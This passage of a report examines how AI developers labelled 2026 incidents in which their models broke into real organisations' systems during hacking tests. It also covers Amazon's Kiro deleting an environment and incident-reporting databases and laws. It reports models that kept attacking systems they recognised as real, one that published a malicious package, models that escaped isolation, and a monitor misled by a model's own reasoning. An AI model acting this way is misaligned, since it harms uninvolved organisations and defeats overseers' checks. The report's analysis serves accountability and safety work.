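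These examples support the view of insurers as private regulators, but the insurers' success depended on shared data and on harm that was easy to see. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers may model crashes of automated cars, which are public and frequent. They doubt that insurers can do the same for chatbots that give bad advice or agents that transfer money wrongly, where outsiders may never learn that AI played a part. Insurers can also lose customers if they ask too many questions. CSIS, which is more hopeful about insurers, likewise says that AI insurers are mostly "regulating by withdrawal".

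Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require companies to report incidents, because cyber insurers failed for more than two decades to collect enough data on their own. Trout and colleagues favour insurance but also conclude that some compulsory disclosure will probably be necessary. They cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging findings to protect the customers from lawsuits.

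## AI companies' own incidents and the schemes for recording them

An AI company that investigates its own model has records that insurers lack, including the prompts the model received, the commands it ran and the reasoning it wrote. It can also rerun the model to see whether the behaviour recurs. But the company also decides how to classify the incident and how much to publish, and it has a reputation to protect. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. Three of the four initially attributed the break-ins mainly to a badly configured test.

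### The first label: an operational failure

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of information. Companies run them to learn how well a new model can hack, and switch off the safeguards that would normally stop it.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that three of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environments, built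 by an outside company called Irregular, connected to the internet. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the intrusions, and nor had the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach.

The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, which had the same name as the fictional target, and continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. An unreleased research model stopped when it worked out that its target was not part of the exercise.

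Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model in a test, and alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions. Anthropic argued that the models had reasonably mistaken real systems for simulated ones. Most of its proposed remedies were changes to the tests, such as checking internet access beforehand and stating which systems were in scope. But it also said that the lengths Mythos 5 had gone to were not ideal, and that it would give the model more training on this.

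There is a good case for the familiar label. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called OpenAI's breach a containment problem that long-established security practices cover, and in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* he drew the same lesson from Anthropic's. Sophos has a commercial interest in this view, but Anthropic also believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. CTV News likewise attributed the breaches to a "configuration error". Chan's (2026) headline, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, suggests an escape, which describes OpenAI's case better because the Claude models used a connection somebody had left open.

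### What Anthropic withdrew in September

On 9 September Anthropic published a longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. Staff found it while gathering transcripts for an outside reviewer. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

The company also withdrew its explanation that the models had attacked real systems because they mistook those systems for part of the simulation. It had inferred Claude's beliefs from its written reasoning, and now considered that evidence too weak for such a strong claim.

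Several experiments changed Anthropic's view. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points within the original run, after editing the record to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but still took offensive actions, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic called this recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to complete a task. The researchers also showed separate copies of the model individual results from the run, without the preceding history. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic called the problem this revealed biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

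In July, Anthropic had tentatively suggested that its more advanced models might respond better. The research model's decision to stop also turned out to be weaker evidence for this than it had seemed. When researchers restarted the model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again only about 5% of the time.

A separate incident suggests that the open connection was not the whole explanation. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

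Anthropic's evidence is limited. Its four incidents comprise only seven runs by four models. Anthropic also built simulated versions of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models. But the software running those simulations tried to provoke bad behaviour, and the models acted harmfully only after correctly concluding that something in the scene was fake.

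The instructions also mattered a great deal, since Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack far less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cautions that a harmful action alone does not prove misalignment, and that closer study of worrying behaviour has mostly found benign explanations. At Anthropic, however, closer study led to a less benign explanation than the initial one.

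### Why the company gave both labels

In its September analysis, Anthropic calls the configuration error the "proximate cause" and the misaligned behaviour a "second failure" that the error exposed. The table lists the remedies that follow from each label.

| | Misconfiguration | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | The testing company and the staff who run tests | The staff who train the model |
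| Main remedies | Verify isolation before each test; state limits as instructions; check that the task can be solved; stop runs that go out of bounds | Remove training tasks that reward cheating; add tasks in which the right response is to give up; look for the behaviour before release |
| What would remain if nobody did anything else | A model willing to attack real systems when it finds a way to reach them | An open connection for the next model to use |

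Only the second label led Anthropic to examine its training. If the inquiry had ended with a faulty network setting, the company would have had no reason to do so. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included a few exercises that taught the model to respect limits, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model for accepting this. Anthropic suspected that these exercises made the model lazy. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers removing the exercises a mistake. It could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, but a later version trained with more such exercises showed less of it.

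The analysis also exposed a weakness in one of Anthropic's monitors, a second model that reads transcripts and flags dangerous actions. In a test on the Mythos 5 run, it flagged about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning described everything as a simulation and the monitor treated that as true. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The safety check relied on information from the system that had gone wrong, as with the Therac-25's false underdose reading.

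Anthropic rightly classified the incidents as more severe examples of known problems, since it had described milder forms of both behaviours in earlier documents about its models. The general lesson was therefore on record before the incidents, yet Anthropic's pre-release tests did not include an exercise that mixed real and simulated signs and could not be solved within its limits.

Companies have reasons to choose either label. A misconfiguration is less embarrassing for a company that sells the model, particularly when a contractor made the mistake. But Anthropic also cites the incidents to argue for a coordinated slowdown in frontier AI development, which gives it a reason to emphasise their seriousness. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the companies' labels. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its interpretation, but has kept the other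 transcripts private, saying it needs to protect the organisations affected.

### Meta and Google

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had exploited a security flaw at another company during a test. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold) quotes a spokesperson who attributed this to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May, also in a test by Irregular. A subheading in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reads "The details point to human error on this one." According to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026), Google learned of the breaches at the end of July and did not think it needed to disclose them publicly.

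The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls the events a problem in the "evaluation supply chain" rather than separate failures by the models. The events had a contractor in common, Irregular, which supports this view and makes Irregular an obvious place to correct the fault for several developers at once. Irregular told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it had resolved the problems and was developing standards for safe testing. Anthropic now requires outside testers to meet conditions before they use its models without safeguards.

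But the contractor's mistake cannot explain why one Claude model continued after recognising that a company was real and another stopped. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Meta and Google models reasoned as Mythos 5 did, because neither company has published a comparable analysis. The public explanation of those models' behaviour covers only the configuration.

### Amazon's "user error"

Amazon had labelled an incident in a similar way months earlier. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business, had followed changes made by Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding tool. Engineers had let the tool act, and it had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. The interruption affected one region of a service that customers use to track their costs.

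Amazon publicly disputed the account. It blamed user error, saying that an engineer's role had broader permissions than it should have and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. In response, it added safeguards, including mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to live systems.

Amazon's explanation of "user error" is partly right, because excessive permissions are an old problem, limiting them is the right remedy, and a careless engineer with the same access could have deleted the same environment. But an ordinary script deletes only what its author told it to delete, whereas Kiro reportedly chose deletion as the way to complete its task. The explanation doesn't address whether a coding tool should be designed to choose something so drastic without asking again. Amazon both employed the user and developed the tool, so it could easily have passed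 a lesson about Kiro to the people who build it. Peer review protects Amazon's own systems, but other companies that use Kiro would benefit more from a published account of why the tool chose to delete, like the one Anthropic gave for Claude.

### A database modelled on aviation

Engineers can learn from another company's failure only if someone records it where they can find it. The AI Incident Database, which listed the TruDi surgery, is meant to provide such records. Its founder, Sean McGregor, modeled it on aviation's accident records and intended it for product managers, risk officers and engineers. It defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment "where an AI system is implicated", but it has no investigators and no equivalent of aviation's confidential reports. Volunteers submit published articles, mostly from the news, and editors review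 them.

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined all 962 incidents in the database in March 2025 and their 4,743 reports. They identified who developed each system, who deployed it and who was harmed. The developer and deployer were the same organisation in almost 45% of incidents, and in 68% of those it was a large technology company. Tesla crashes accounted for 41 incidents.

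Since 2023 the editors have tagged official responses from developers and deployers, hoping to collect the technical detail that news reports lack. By March 2025 only 48 incidents had a tagged response, and most of the 163 tagged reports were not official responses. Some recorded what victims, parents or legislators had done. Others quoted a company's reply to a journalist, and these replies often blamed a user or a supplier. For example, after a hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, made far more errors than advertised, a spokesperson for the developer said customers could adjust it.

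Only five reports were official and volunteered by the company. (The researchers give the total as 64 at this point in their paper, but they also say that 97% of the tagged reports failed the definition, which fits only a total of 163.) One of the five was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its 2016 launch. Another was a security firm's report on a patrol robot that had collided with a toddler. In all five, the company said it intended to improve, but Richards and colleagues found that none explained what the company had learned or would do differently.

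The researchers accept that the database has largely failed to provide engineering lessons, because most entries lack the kind of published investigation that Macrae had for the Uber crash. They argue that it is more useful for learning who takes responsibility after a failure.

Incidents did not attract more accountability when a company was clearly responsible. Anonymous deepfakes provoked the most demands for new laws, even though there was nobody to hold to account. After fake nude images of girls circulated at a New Jersey high school, the database collected 21 responses from parents, the school, police and politicians. Tentative evidence also suggested that organisations received better responses than individuals did. Microsoft opened an inquiry within a month when one of its systems harmed an organisation, but responded to Tay's users with a blog post.

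These comparisons involve small numbers, and the sample is skewed. The articles are almost all in English, and a few editors submitted many of them. One editor told the researchers about stopping the search for articles when new ones added nothing or when time ran out. The database therefore cannot show how often AI systems fail or how often companies respond in general. Its reports are still useful for studying labels because they preserve what companies first said.

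A different problem with automated catalogues is that they can record one incident twice, with conflicting accounts of the harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor whose software writes entries from news stories. It created two entries for Meta's test, so anyone counting entries would count the test twice. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classifies the event as harm to property and disruption of operations. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred.

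### Would the law have required a report?

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The table compares the four kinds of critical safety incident with Anthropic's account, on the assumption that the Claude models qualify.

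| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Anthropic's test incidents |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, causing death or injury | No. The models broke into other systems, and nobody took their weights |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No. The threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
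| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | Arguably a loss of control, but with no reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | Probably not. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal actions or evade oversight |

OpenAI's case comes closer to the fourth kind because its models exploited a flaw to leave an isolated test. But OpenAI could argue that exploiting a flaw is not deception, or that the breach did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

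The high thresholds save the state from handling many minor reports, but they exclude most near misses. SB 53 also would not have informed other developers quickly, because it exempts the reports from public records requests and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Other developers could learn far more from Anthropic's voluntary analysis.

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems on the EU market to report serious incidents to national authorities. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, medical devices and critical infrastructure. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

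- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The usual deadline is 15 days, shortened to ten for a death and two for critical infrastructure.

Article 73 would not apply to the 2026 tests because a general-purpose model in a hacking exercise is not a high-risk system on the market. The Act also exempts most testing before release. Without those obstacles, the strongest argument for reporting would concern data protection, because Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. If these included personal data from Europe, a regulator might see a breach of fundamental rights. Article 55 is more relevant because it requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents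 to the EU's AI Office, but the same definition of "serious" raises the same doubts about harm.

Article 73 goes further than SB 53 in requiring the provider to investigate after reporting, but it does not explain how. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents*, a list last reviewed in June 2026, notes that the Commission's draft guidance covers what to report, to whom and by when, but not how to conduct the investigation. The OECD's common reporting framework sets 29 criteria without explaining how to establish the facts. Both are written as though the person filling in the form already knows what happened, as Anthropic thought it did in July.

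### What an agent incident report needs

An AI agent, a model that takes actions such as running commands or sending messages, can take thousands of steps before anything visibly goes wrong. To explain the failure, investigators need the user's prompts, the model's written reasoning, its browser history or command log, and the permissions it had, which news reports seldom include. Much of this is too sensitive to publish because it may include customers' data or details that would help an attacker, so a confidential report to a regulator or an independent investigator would suit it better than a public database.

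One framework for analysing agent incidents sorts causes into three types. System factors come from how the developer built and trained the agent, contextual factors from the situation it was in, and cognitive errors from how it interpreted that situation. All three contributed to the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic had removed exercises that might have taught the model to stop, the test had an open internet connection although the prompt described it as having none, and the model misread evidence that it was on the real internet. On a form with one box for the cause, Anthropic would have had to choose among them. AI Investigations similarly criticises a Microsoft taxonomy for separating misalignment, misuse and operational failure, which are often inseparable in practice.

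Applying a framework still requires access to the records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has documented dozens of other incidents in which agents misbehaved at the major AI companies. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations in depth. The investigations would cover what drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced it.

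Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from before and after the incidents and talk to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. This is far more access than the NTSB's investigators had to Tesla's software after the Williston crash. But METR can investigate only if a company agrees, whereas the NTSB has the legal power to investigate.
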